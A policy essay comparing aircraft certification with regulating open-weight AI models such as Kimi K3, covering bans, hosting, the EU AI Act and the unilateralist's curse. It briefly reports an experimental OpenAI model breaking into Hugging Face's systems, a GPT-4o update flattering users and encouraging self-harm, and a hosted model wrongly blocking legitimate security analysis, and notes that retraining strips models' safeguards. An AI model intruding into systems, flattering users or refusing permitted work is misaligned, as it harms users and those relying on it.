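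This weakens the containment argument but doesn't defeat it. The harm did fall on the people who used the product, as the locality premise predicts. But because other countries had relied on the original review, those people were spread across the world rather than mainly in the country that made the mistake. The power to exclude a product does little good until someone has a reason to exclude it, and a country that relies on another's review has given up one of the main ways of finding a reason. Frances Kelsey, for example, found her reason to exclude thalidomide by reading the application herself.

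A closer European look in 2017 might not have found the fault. An international panel that reviewed the certification reported in October 2019 that the FAA's engineers had not fully understood MCAS. If they had, the panel thought, they would probably have seen that Boeing was using the tail in a new way and demanded a separate analysis. Under the current procedures, a novel use of existing technology entitles the second authority to take a closer look. But that authority learns about novel features largely from the applicant and the first authority. If the manufacturer obscures something and the first authority misses it, the second may never know to ask. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

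Repeating the whole certification in every country would be a poor remedy, because few countries have the engineers for it, and those engineers would mostly be reading the same documents from Boeing. A few authorities that examine the design themselves may provide more assurance than a hundred that approve it without doing so. Before the crashes, the trend was toward less independent review. EASA's *FAQ n.44038* (2018) describes the March 2018 revision, which introduced the streamlined route for some type certificates, as the first milestone in a plan to improve validation. The training company Sassofia (2026) writes that EASA now examines new Boeing designs much more closely, particularly their flight controls and cockpit systems. This is a trade blog's account, but it is consistent with how EASA handled the MAX's return.

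### Refusal as trade pressure

Article 15 lets each side decide what level of protection is appropriate, so a government could also refuse an aircraft for reasons unrelated to safety. Regulators have long tried to keep such reasons separate from safety. The FAA (1982) described its bilateral airworthiness agreements as technical agreements, not trade agreements, intended to spare manufacturers from repeating tests in every importing country.

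On 29 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States was revoking the certificates of Bombardier's Global Express business jets and of all other aircraft made in Canada. AIN (2026) reports that he meant the measure to last until Canada certified jets made by Gulfstream, Bombardier's American rival, and that he also threatened a 50 percent tariff. He named no fault in the Canadian aircraft. As ch-aviation points out, he had no direct legal mandate to decertify them, because certification is the FAA's job. The FAA had not expected the announcement, judging by the headline of Private Jet Card Comparisons' *FAA caught off-guard by Trump call to 'decertify' Bombardier jets* (2026).

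He had a point about the delay. Gulfstream's G500 and G600 had received American certificates in 2018 and 2019, and EASA had approved them too, but Canada still had not approved them. Canada may have had technical objections, or it may have been protecting Bombardier, or Gulfstream's application may have sat in a queue. EASA's approval is only weak evidence against a serious safety problem, because authorities can differ in good faith, as they did over the MAX.

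On 12 February, the head of Bombardier said he expected Canada to approve Gulfstream's jets soon (Bloomberg Government, *Bombardier Sees Gulfstream Nod in Canada Soon After Trump Threat*, 2026). Canada certified the G500 and G600 three days later (Bloomberg Government, *Canada Approves Some Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats*, 2026). That approval did not include the G700 and G800, which Trump had also named.

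Trump's threat is good evidence that a government can try to use certification as a trade weapon. The Canadian delay is much weaker evidence, because nobody outside Transport Canada can easily tell caution from protectionism. That is a drawback of leaving countries free to refuse. The EU reduces the problem by letting countries object to a medicine only on narrow grounds.

Pressure can also make certificates less reliable as evidence for other countries. If Canada's engineers hurried because of a tariff, a third country that relies on Canadian approvals has learned less about the Gulfstreams than it thinks. It can't tell from the new certificates whether the engineers hurried or finished their work and were satisfied.

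Carrying out the threat would have been expensive for Americans. Around 5,400 Canadian-made aircraft registered in the United States were in service, including regional jets that airlines use every day and about 150 Global Expresses. A country that bans an aircraft it already flies has to replace it, which discourages frivolous bans but also makes authorities slow to order necessary ones.

### Why a grounding holds

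Authorities could ground the Boeing 737 MAX within days largely because there were only 387 of them, operated by 59 airlines. Boeing knew where it had delivered each one. Every aircraft had a serial number and an entry on a national register, so an authority could look up which airlines to call.

Airliners are also very hard to hide. When Britain closed its airspace to the MAX on the afternoon of 12 March, two Turkish Airlines flights already on their way there turned around, and anyone with a flight-tracking app could watch them do it. An airline that defied the order would have needed an airport, air traffic controllers and a licensed crew to cooperate, and it would probably have lost its insurance.

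Even an airline that got away with a few flights could not have kept going for long, because airliners need constant inspection and a steady supply of parts, which normally come with documents that trace them to an approved manufacturer. Authorities also correct designs through maintenance. When the FAA discovered cracks in DC-10s in 1979, it sent inspection orders to American operators and passed them on to foreign ones. Boeing and the airlines likewise modified each MAX before it went back into service. Authorities can therefore largely reverse a mistaken approval of an aircraft, because they can find every copy and either have it repaired or keep it on the ground.

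All of this depends on the country of registry. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western leasing companies demanded the return of several hundred jets, and Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of the many that were registered there. Russia put the aircraft on its own register, and its airlines kept flying them with parts bought through third countries or stripped from other planes. Bermuda could not ground the jets inside Russia, though European governments could still keep them out of European airports.

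## What can a country still block once a model's weights are published?

A country can still block some uses of a published model, because the model needs a computer to run on and most people get their models from a small number of companies. Unlike the jets Russia seized, copied weights don't need spare parts or a place to land, so a country can't stop them by denying either. How much it can block depends on how far the model has already spread.

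### From upload to product

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put it within one generation of the best American models.

Moonshot AI uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, an American company that runs the main public site for sharing models. The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so they fit on one ordinary hard disk and download in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection. The licence excludes no country and lets anyone copy, modify, republish and sell the model, but businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement once they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year.

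People who downloaded Kimi K3 didn't have to work out how to run it, either. vLLM is a widely used free program for running models, and its team's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support for the model on the day the weights came out.

Other people then made compressed versions, which store the weights less precisely to make the file smaller. Unsloth, a company that makes such versions, offers a 594-gigabyte one in its guide *Kimi K3*. It picks the same next token (roughly, the next word) as the original about 79 percent of the time. An 861-gigabyte version does so about 90 percent of the time. DevQuasar's *Very Large GGUFs* collection and AtomicBot's *Kimi K3 GGUF* also offer compressed copies. AtomicBot says that most people can't run its version, and that it made the files partly as an archive, so that they already exist when people have hardware that can run them.

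If Moonshot deleted its upload, all of these would remain. An order to Hugging Face could remove them together, since they are hosted there too, but it would not affect the copies on people's own disks or on download sites in China.

Developers also retrain published models for new purposes and rename them. Composer 2, a model inside the programming tool Cursor, began as a version of Kimi. The delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These examples come from a Reuters report, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A traveller who asks Airbnb for a refund may be using a Chinese model without downloading anything, and probably without knowing it.

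Even a developer that wants its weights back can't get them. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which users download from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta quickly sent takedown notices to websites, including GitHub and Hugging Face, but failed to stop the weights from spreading. Within two weeks of the leak, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and a Stanford team had spent less than $600 retraining it to follow instructions. Stanford soon took its public demonstration offline, but others had already copied the method. In July, Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor.

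### Safeguards and hardware

Retraining removes a model's built-in refusals. Many models also come with separate filters that check inputs and outputs, but these are even easier to get rid of because a user can choose not to run them. Developers can make the retraining take more work, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards. People have already shared thousands of models retrained for this purpose.

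Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. So if a regulator approves an open-weight model because it refuses dangerous requests, versions that don't refuse will soon circulate too.

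Hardware is a more serious obstacle. According to vLLM, Kimi K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. People have run it on fewer. One user reported on Moonshot AI's download page that the full model ran on 16 H200s, which are older than the B200, and started up in 13 minutes. A commenter on Hugging Face estimated that the cheapest practical home setup would cost about $100,000, for 16 small Nvidia machines that anyone can buy in a shop. Unsloth ran its smallest version of the model on four B200s.

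These figures come from enthusiasts, and nobody has audited them. Still, they all suggest that a laptop can't run Kimi K3 but that a mid-sized company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could. For now, the price of the hardware probably stops more individuals from running it than any law does.

The cost of hardware is a poor substitute for import controls, because it excludes people who can't afford the chips, whether or not they are dangerous. People can rent chips by the hour, including from companies abroad, and many smaller models run on much cheaper machines. The cost also falls every year. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years.

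### What governments have tried

Governments have discussed many ways to keep foreign models out but have adopted few, and most of those cover hosted apps or government computers.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Whom it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on government use | Agencies, and contractors working for them | All other users | Adopted by the US government and several US states |
| App removal | App stores and the app's operator | Anyone who runs the weights | Adopted against DeepSeek's app in Italy and, temporarily, South Korea |
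| Disclosure duty | Companies that use the model | Private users, and companies that don't know what is in the software they buy | Considered in the US |
| Entity listing | Companies that supply the developer | People who download from the developer | Adopted against Zhipu, considered for Moonshot |
| Liability for hosting | Download sites and cloud companies within reach | Foreign hosts and existing copies | Considered in the US |
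| Network blocking | Internet providers | People who use mirrors, private networks or hard disks | Adopted by China against Hugging Face |
| Licence that excludes a territory | Users who respect the licence | Users who don't | Adopted by a few developers, not by Moonshot |
| General import ban | Everyone, on paper | Anyone the police don't find | Proposed in the US Senate in 2025, not enacted |

The most detailed of the adopted measures is the American order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products immediately and to remove any they already had. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. An agency that can't manage without one of these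 products may apply for an exception within 60 days. The order is dated 24 July, but the government didn't publish it until 20 October.

Most of the department's reasons concern the hosted version. It worries that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law lets the state see what is on them. Someone who runs the weights on their own server sends nothing to China, so the relevant warning for them is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

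Contractors must also comply. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a law firm's note on an earlier order of the same type, explains that a contractor may neither supply a banned product to the government nor use one to perform the contract. The contractor may still use the product in its other work. According to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), the order on DeepSeek does not ban private businesses or individuals from using it.

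American states acted earlier. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* dates Virginia's ban to 11 February 2025. The ban covers state devices and networks, and Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) quotes wording that applies to anyone using state-run wifi. A visitor would therefore break the rule by downloading DeepSeek over a government office's wifi, but could lawfully download it over a café's.

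Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. A government can refuse to buy something for almost any reason, but forbidding private citizens to download a file raises legal problems. President Trump's advisers considered using the law on economic emergencies, but that law exempts "information or informational materials". In 2020, American judges relied partly on that exemption to stop a ban on TikTok. It is unclear whether a file of weights would also be exempt. Sharma thinks a ban on downloading weights might not be lawful.

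App removal is easier because Apple and Google control most app distribution on phones. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores in January 2025, while the data protection authority was questioning the company. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads for about two months after the privacy regulator intervened. Both regulators were concerned about personal data sent to a hosted service, and neither measure affected the weights.

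The US Entity List restricts what American companies may send to a listed foreign company, such as chips, but not what they receive from it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* understandably calls it a "puzzling idea" to impose export controls on imports. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face tried to use an American hosted model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own machines. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, but the listing had not kept its model out of an American company, which in this case benefited from using it.

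Just Security suggests that developers who think a Chinese rival has stolen their work could also complain to the International Trade Commission, which can order customs officers to keep infringing goods out. But in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in the ClearCorrect case that the commission's power over "articles" covers only material things, so it could not exclude digital models of patients' teeth that a company sent from Pakistan to Texas. Under that ruling, the commission might be able to exclude a hard disk containing weights, but it could not exclude a download.

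### Hosts, networks and licences

A rule against hosting would reach much further than any of these. Sharma writes that the Trump administration was reportedly weighing an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That would affect Hugging Face, the big cloud companies and chip makers that also offer models. NVIDIA (2026) has offered Kimi K3 on its site since August and leaves it to users to add suitable guardrails. For open-weight models, these companies are the closest equivalent to the pharmacies and insurers that keep unapproved medicines from selling. If they stopped hosting a model, most businesses would lose the only convenient way to use it.

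The administration had not issued such an order by mid-November, when Reuters reported that officials had stopped short of restricting Chinese AI companies. Industry had strongly opposed restrictions, and more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad limits on open models.

A government can also tell internet providers to block a download site. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, although Chinese companies publish many of the most popular models there. Chinese developers get around the block by using mirror sites that copy its contents and Alibaba's domestic alternative. The authorities seem not to mind much, so this is weak evidence about what a determined government could do. It does show that people can still get files from a blocked site, because anyone with a connection that reaches it can copy them to a server inside the country.

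Some developers try to exclude certain countries themselves. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models, for example, excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. A European company with a cautious legal department will avoid these models. But the clause mainly protects Tencent from European law. It gives Europeans little protection from the models, because only Tencent can sue over a breach of its licence, and it has little reason to look for one.

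Licence terms also get lost as developers reuse and modify models. Jewitt and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, compared the licences of 1.6 million models with those of 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of the cases where a model went into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive terms and released the result under a permissive licence. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the family trees of nearly two million models and also found a drift toward more permissive licences, often in breach of the original terms. Neither study examines territorial clauses separately, which are rare, and a developer who ignores an attribution rule might take a rule about Europe more seriously. But if about a third of restrictive terms are lost in a single step, few are likely to remain after several.

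### Knowing which model is running

Every measure in the table except app removal and network blocking depends on someone knowing which model they are dealing with. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China reported, after a seven-month investigation, that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models and that "much of that use is hard to track". Their chairmen compare the models with the Huawei equipment that Congress is paying about $5 billion to remove from American telephone networks. They think the models will be harder to remove, because someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into products that don't mention its origin. Replacing a model can take months of work.

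The committees want the government to act against these models, so they have some reason to make the problem sound large. They asked three companies for documents and held closed meetings with others, which isn't a survey. But other evidence supports the first half of the finding. Chinese models were the three most used in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites CNBC figures for American companies on OpenRouter. Chinese models have handled more than 30 percent of those companies' traffic every week since early February, and as much as 46 percent. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around on price, so Chinese models' share across the whole economy is probably lower.

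Those figures don't cover models that companies run on their own servers, which the committees couldn't trace. An exact copy of a file is easy to recognise because its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, matches the original's. But compressing or retraining the model changes the fingerprint. Researchers are working on ways to recognise a model's descendants from their weights or behaviour, which Casper and colleagues list as an open problem. Even with such methods, an investigator would still need access to the server.

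The American government has had trouble keeping track of which AI models it uses. Reuters found in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The DeepSeek order would not have covered that model because it came from a different company.

In November the administration was considering requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped that the embarrassment would discourage companies from using the models, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Airbnb replied that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the few Chinese ones through approved American providers. A disclosure requirement would work reasonably well for a company like Airbnb, which knows which models it runs, but a hotel may not know which model is behind a chatbot that its booking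 software supplier bought from another company.

### What the EU can order

The European Union has gone further on paper than anyone else. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request lesser measures, such as fixing a serious risk found in an evaluation. It has been able to enforce these powers since August 2026, and a provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

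The Act defines recall for an AI system, which is a finished product such as a chatbot, but not for a model. Recalling a system means getting it back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawal means stopping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market.

Most of this definition doesn't fit downloaded weights, because a user who sends a file back still has a copy. Moonshot cannot remotely disable a copy of Kimi K3 in Lyon, and it doesn't know who has one. It could only delete its own upload, ask other sites to delete theirs, publish a warning and perhaps offer a safer version. These steps are closer to a product warning than to the grounding of the 737 MAX. A developer that made people register before downloading could also write to each of them, which would at least reach the first recipients.

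If the Commission announced that a model was unsafe and asked for its recall, most European companies would stop using it, and so would their insurers' other clients. National authorities can also order finished AI systems off the market, including a chatbot built on the model. But the Act doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and the Commission has no practical way to find their copies.

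Reaching the developer is a further difficulty. The strictest duties, including one to assess and reduce serious risks, apply to models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, unless the developer can rebut the presumption that such a model is risky. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used for Kimi K3. A standard rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. With 104 billion parameters active at a time, Kimi K3 would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens:

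10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³

Moonshot trained Kimi K3's smaller predecessor, Kimi K2, on about 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 is very probably above the EU's threshold. In that case Moonshot must appoint a representative in the EU, even though the model is open. But it would be hard to collect a fine from Moonshot, because its assets are mostly in China.

Someone who retrains the model can also become responsible as a provider, but under the Commission's 2025 guidelines this normally happens only if the retraining takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards requires negligible computing power, as Gomes points out, so the people who make the most dangerous changes are the least likely to count as providers.

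The same guidelines cover developers who exclude Europe to avoid its law. If a developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, and a company builds the model into a product for the European market anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. It takes on the duties the developer avoided, including some it can hardly fulfil. For example, it would have to summarise the training data, which only the developer knows. The rule therefore strongly deters businesses that know about it, and it gives the Commission a company it can act against. It wouldn't apply to Kimi K3, whose licence allows use in Europe, so Moonshot remains the provider.

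### Do bans stop only the law-abiding?

Opponents of restrictions often call them unenforceable. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes. On this view, an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers but not bad actors abroad, who would download the files.

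MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, compares this to the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments have still banned guns, child abuse images and copyright infringement. He points out that most people have to get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would push dangerous models onto the dark web and make them unattractive to ordinary users.

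Published weights are much more like pirated films than guns, because people can copy them and send them online, while each gun has to be manufactured. After more than two decades of lawsuits and blocked websites, a determined person can still find a pirated film within minutes. Enforcement did help push casual users toward legal services, and MacCarthy predicts roughly the same effect for AI.

Distinguishing harm to users from harm through misuse resolves most of the disagreement. Insecure code mainly threatens the customers of ordinary businesses, which obey the law, so a ban that stops only the law-abiding would prevent most of that harm. If the danger is that someone uses the model to design a pathogen, a ban that stops 99 percent of users may achieve very little, because the remaining one percent includes the people it was meant to stop. MacCarthy illustrates the danger with a Chinese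 model, stripped of its safeguards, that answered a question about making poliovirus to start a pandemic. His proposal would be least effective against that kind of harm. He concedes that the real enforcement problem is offshore, and would solve it by cooperating with China.

Even if everyone wanted to obey a ban, its scope would be hard to define. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks whether a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a derivative that someone hosts in Europe. Regulators face a milder version of this problem with modified aircraft, because aircraft modifications are documented.

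Gomes makes a different objection, that restriction moves risk to where nobody is watching. If governments restrict models without offering a supervised alternative, he expects users to turn to informal channels and to providers in countries with weaker rules. He cites a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, in which 69 percent of organisations had evidence or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, and a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips.

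This evidence shows that some people evade bans, which few people doubt, but not that bans make things worse. The Gartner figure counts organisations where at least one person broke the rules, not the employees who obeyed them, and neither example concerns published weights. The objection is also weaker in one respect for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a copy on a private server is already unsupervised and a ban can't reduce oversight of it.

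The objection is stronger against a rule that applies only to American hosts. A small company that uses Kimi K3 through a provider in Texas leaves some record there, and its data stays in the country. If the provider had to stop, the company might switch to Moonshot's own service and send its customers' data to China, which is what the Department of Homeland Security fears. A sensible government would therefore restrict the foreign-hosted service first, or at the same time.

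MacCarthy and Just Security both propose letting any model that passes a safety test onto the American market. Open weights help with testing because a country can examine the model without the developer's permission, even if it can't keep the model out. NIST, the American standards agency, has already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3.

### Who would stop using a banned model

A large company would usually comply with a ban on a model. It has lawyers and auditors, its insurers and customers ask questions, and it has too much to lose from secretly running a banned model. If Congress banned Qwen, Airbnb would almost certainly replace it. This might take months and raise its costs, and it might discover another Chinese model in software it had bought, but the ban would largely work.

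Small companies are harder to predict. Many don't own the hardware to run a model like Kimi K3, so they would lose access if their host stopped offering it. Some would switch to a host abroad because it was cheap and nobody was likely to check. Others would keep using a banned model without knowing it, inside a product with an unfamiliar name. When the startup investor Y Combinator surveyed the founders it works with, nearly half of those who replied used open-weight models in their products, so a ban on the Chinese ones could affect many young companies.

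An individual can't afford to run Kimi K3 at home but can run a smaller model on a good personal computer. If Hugging Face removed a banned model, most people would use another model, just as most people don't bother to pirate films. Those who already had a copy would probably keep it. The police could find the copy only by searching the computer, and they would be unlikely to do that for a file that millions of people had legally downloaded a month before.

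A determined attacker needs to obtain the weights only once, and may well have them before any government decides the model is dangerous. The main remaining obstacle is hardware, which a criminal group can buy, rent under a false name or use without owning. The group can also run the model in a country where that is legal and attack from there.

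## How much more does one lenient approval cost when no country can refuse?

Such an attacker can use a model if even one country has approved its release. The more countries can approve releases, the more likely it is that one of them will approve a dangerous model. A simple calculation illustrates how quickly this risk can grow. Its numbers are hypothetical because nobody knows how often AI regulators would make mistakes.

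Suppose ten countries each have a regulator, and a developer submits a dangerous model to all ten. Each regulator has a 5 percent chance of approving it by mistake, independently of the others. Each country that gets the model suffers one unit of harm.

If countries can block imports and a model harms only its users, each mistake harms only the country that made it. The average number of countries harmed is then 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

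Now suppose that the first approval puts the weights on a public download site. The ten countries stay safe only if all ten regulators get it right, so the chance of harm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Any mistaken approval now harms all ten countries, so the average number of countries harmed is 4.0. That is eight times as much damage, though the regulators make no more mistakes than before.

The chance that at least one regulator approves a model too leniently is 40 percent whether or not other countries can refuse it. But when they can refuse, a lenient approval usually harms one country, and the others can learn from what happens there.

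| Regulators' chance of wrongly approving | Chance that at least one approves | Average countries harmed, with gates | Average countries harmed, without gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 5% | 40% | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Twenty at 5% | 64% | 1.0 | 12.8 |
| Nine at 5%, one that never errs | 37% | 0.45 | 3.7 |
| Nine at 1%, one at 50% | 54% | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Ten at 0.5% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Without gates, a careful regulator gives its own country little protection. If nine regulators each err 1 percent of the time and the tenth errs half the time, all ten countries face a 54 percent risk. With gates, the nine countries with careful regulators would each face a 1 percent risk. In practice, a developer could also find out which regulator was lenient and apply there first.

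A country that perfects its own regulator only reduces the joint risk from 40 to 37 percent. Hedlin similarly argues that if the United States abandoned open-weight models, Chinese ones would keep spreading. To cut the joint risk to 5 percent, all ten regulators would have to reduce their error rates to about 0.5 percent, a tenth of what they were.

It would be easier to let only one country, chosen in advance, approve the release. The average number of countries harmed then returns to 0.5, but there is a 5 percent chance that the model harms all ten. With gates and independent mistakes, that chance is about one in ten trillion. A government might reasonably prefer the gates even though the averages are equal, because a disaster that hits every country leaves none unharmed to send help.

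### Mistakes that regulators share

Real regulators would probably tend to make the same mistakes, because they would often run the same tests and read the same developer documents. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward a working attack on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Both agencies may therefore miss anything that ExploitBench misses.

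In the extreme case, all ten regulators approve a dangerous model together or refuse it together. The average is then 0.5 countries with or without gates, because no country refuses a model that another has approved.

Something in between is more likely. Suppose that nine out of ten dangerous models are so obviously dangerous that no regulator approves them. The tenth behaves well in tests, and each regulator has an even chance of approving it. Each regulator's overall error rate is still 5 percent. The chance that at least one approves a given dangerous model is

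0.1 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.10

Without gates, the average is therefore 1.0 country. Losing the gates doubles the harm instead of multiplying it by eight.

Shared mistakes can still be harmful. The calculation holds each regulator's error rate at 5 percent, but that rate could rise if all ten adopt the same bad test. The calculation also leaves out what happens after someone discovers the mistake. The authorities that had relied on the American certification of the 737 MAX could still ground the aircraft after the crashes. The power to block a product is useful even to a country that has made the same mistake as everyone else, because the country can use that power later.

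### When refusing countries still get hurt

So far we have assumed that harm stays with users, but harm through misuse can cross borders. Let f be the share of the full harm that a refusing country still suffers when at least one other country has the model. Refusal protects the country completely if f is 0 and not at all if f is 1.

With gates, the average total harm becomes

0.5 + 3.5f

The 0.5 is the harm to countries that approved the model themselves. The 3.5 (4.0 minus 0.5) is the average number of countries that refused the model while another approved it. Those countries would bear the full harm without gates, but bear only a fraction f of it with them.

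If only one seventh of the harm crosses borders (f = 1/7), the average total harm doubles to 1.0. If half does, it is about 2.25. A perfect gate saves 3.5 × (1 − f), so its benefit shrinks as f rises.

The value of f depends on the danger. It is close to 0 for insecure code and would be close to 1 for an engineered pandemic. It could exceed 1 for hacking if defenders in the refusing country obeyed the ban and so lacked a tool that their attackers had.

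The formula gives f the same value whether one other country has the model or nine do. This simplification is roughly right when the danger is a few determined attackers, who can go wherever the model is. But it overstates the harm from ordinary fraud, which would grow with the number of people who have access.

When f is near 1, import gates have little effect, and the outcome depends heavily on how many regulators can make the mistake. Country B is exposed to country A's decision whether or not B has promised to recognise it.

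### The unilateralist's curse

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which gives the chance that at least one of N people makes a mistake when each independently has a chance p of making one, also appears in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead and the temperature drops for everybody.

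The unilateralist's curse arises when any member of a group can act for the whole group. The most optimistic member then decides, and that member has probably overestimated the benefits. This happens even if everyone means well and nobody is biased. A regulator that wants to help its own country's AI company would make the problem worse.

In their calculation, each agent estimates a project's value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single agent mistakenly goes ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 percent with four agents and 82 percent with ten. With ten agents, that chance falls to 21 percent if the true value is −2 and to about 1 percent if it is −3.

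So the curse mostly leads to the approval of things that are only mildly bad, provided that huge misjudgements are as rare as a bell curve implies. They may be more common with AI, because regulators have so little evidence about catastrophic harm.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss several ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. Each agent can require a larger expected benefit before acting, with a higher threshold in larger groups. Or the group can let one arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest, which amounts to having a single fixed approver. This removes the bias toward action but leaves everyone subject to that member's prejudices.

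Requiring more than one approval works better. If publication needed approval from two of the ten regulators instead of one, the chance of wrongly releasing the dangerous model would fall from 40 to 8.6 percent, and requiring three would lower it to 1.2 percent. These figures again assume that regulators make mistakes independently, and two regulators relying on the same test might provide little more protection than one.

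"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests deferring to existing laws, but notes that this fails across borders. If everyone obeys their national law, the curse applies to countries instead of individuals, and the country that thinks best of the project allows it. The same problem applies to published weights, because other countries can't stop them at the border.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection that the world owes a lot to people who acted alone. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises that concession. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to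 dissent that the curse partly corrected another bias.

It is hard to say whether AI regulators would approve too many releases or too few. Companies and governments have strong commercial reasons to want releases, which suggests that there would already be too many. But the drug lag suggests that regulators can be too cautious. If AI regulators were also too cautious, an occasional lenient one would do some good.

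### Safe models that some countries refuse

Safe models also become more widely available by the same arithmetic. Suppose each regulator wrongly refuses a safe model 20 percent of the time. If countries can block models at their borders, two of the ten go without it on average. If one approval makes the model available everywhere, all ten countries get it unless every regulator refuses, which has about a one in ten million chance of happening.

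Whether the world is better off without gates depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. Suppose one model in twenty is dangerous and all the harm falls on users. Over twenty models, losing the gates adds 3.5 countries' worth of harm from the dangerous one and two countries' worth of benefit from each of the other nineteen, or 38 in all. Losing the gates would therefore make the world worse off only if a dangerous model did a country more than about eleven times as much harm as a safe one did it good. A model that writes insecure code might not do that much harm, but one that helped someone start a pandemic would do far more.

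Giving every country a veto would be a poor solution. All ten regulators would approve a safe model only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the world would lose most safe models. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, where the most pessimistic member decides.

Stricter regulation would work surprisingly well if regulators' mistakes were independent. Under the same bell-curve assumption, cutting wrongful approvals from 5 to 0.5 percent would make each regulator refuse about 53 percent of safe models instead of 20. But 99.8 percent of safe models would still be released, because each needs only one approval. The obstacle is political, since each regulator would have to refuse about half of the safe models it saw, knowing that any other country could undo its work by relaxing its own standard.

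Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July industry letter against broad limits on open models, argues that open weights let small businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own. The signatories add that customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of released weights, but argue that defenders need comparable models if attackers have advanced AI, and that outside researchers can find and fix more problems when they can examine the weights.

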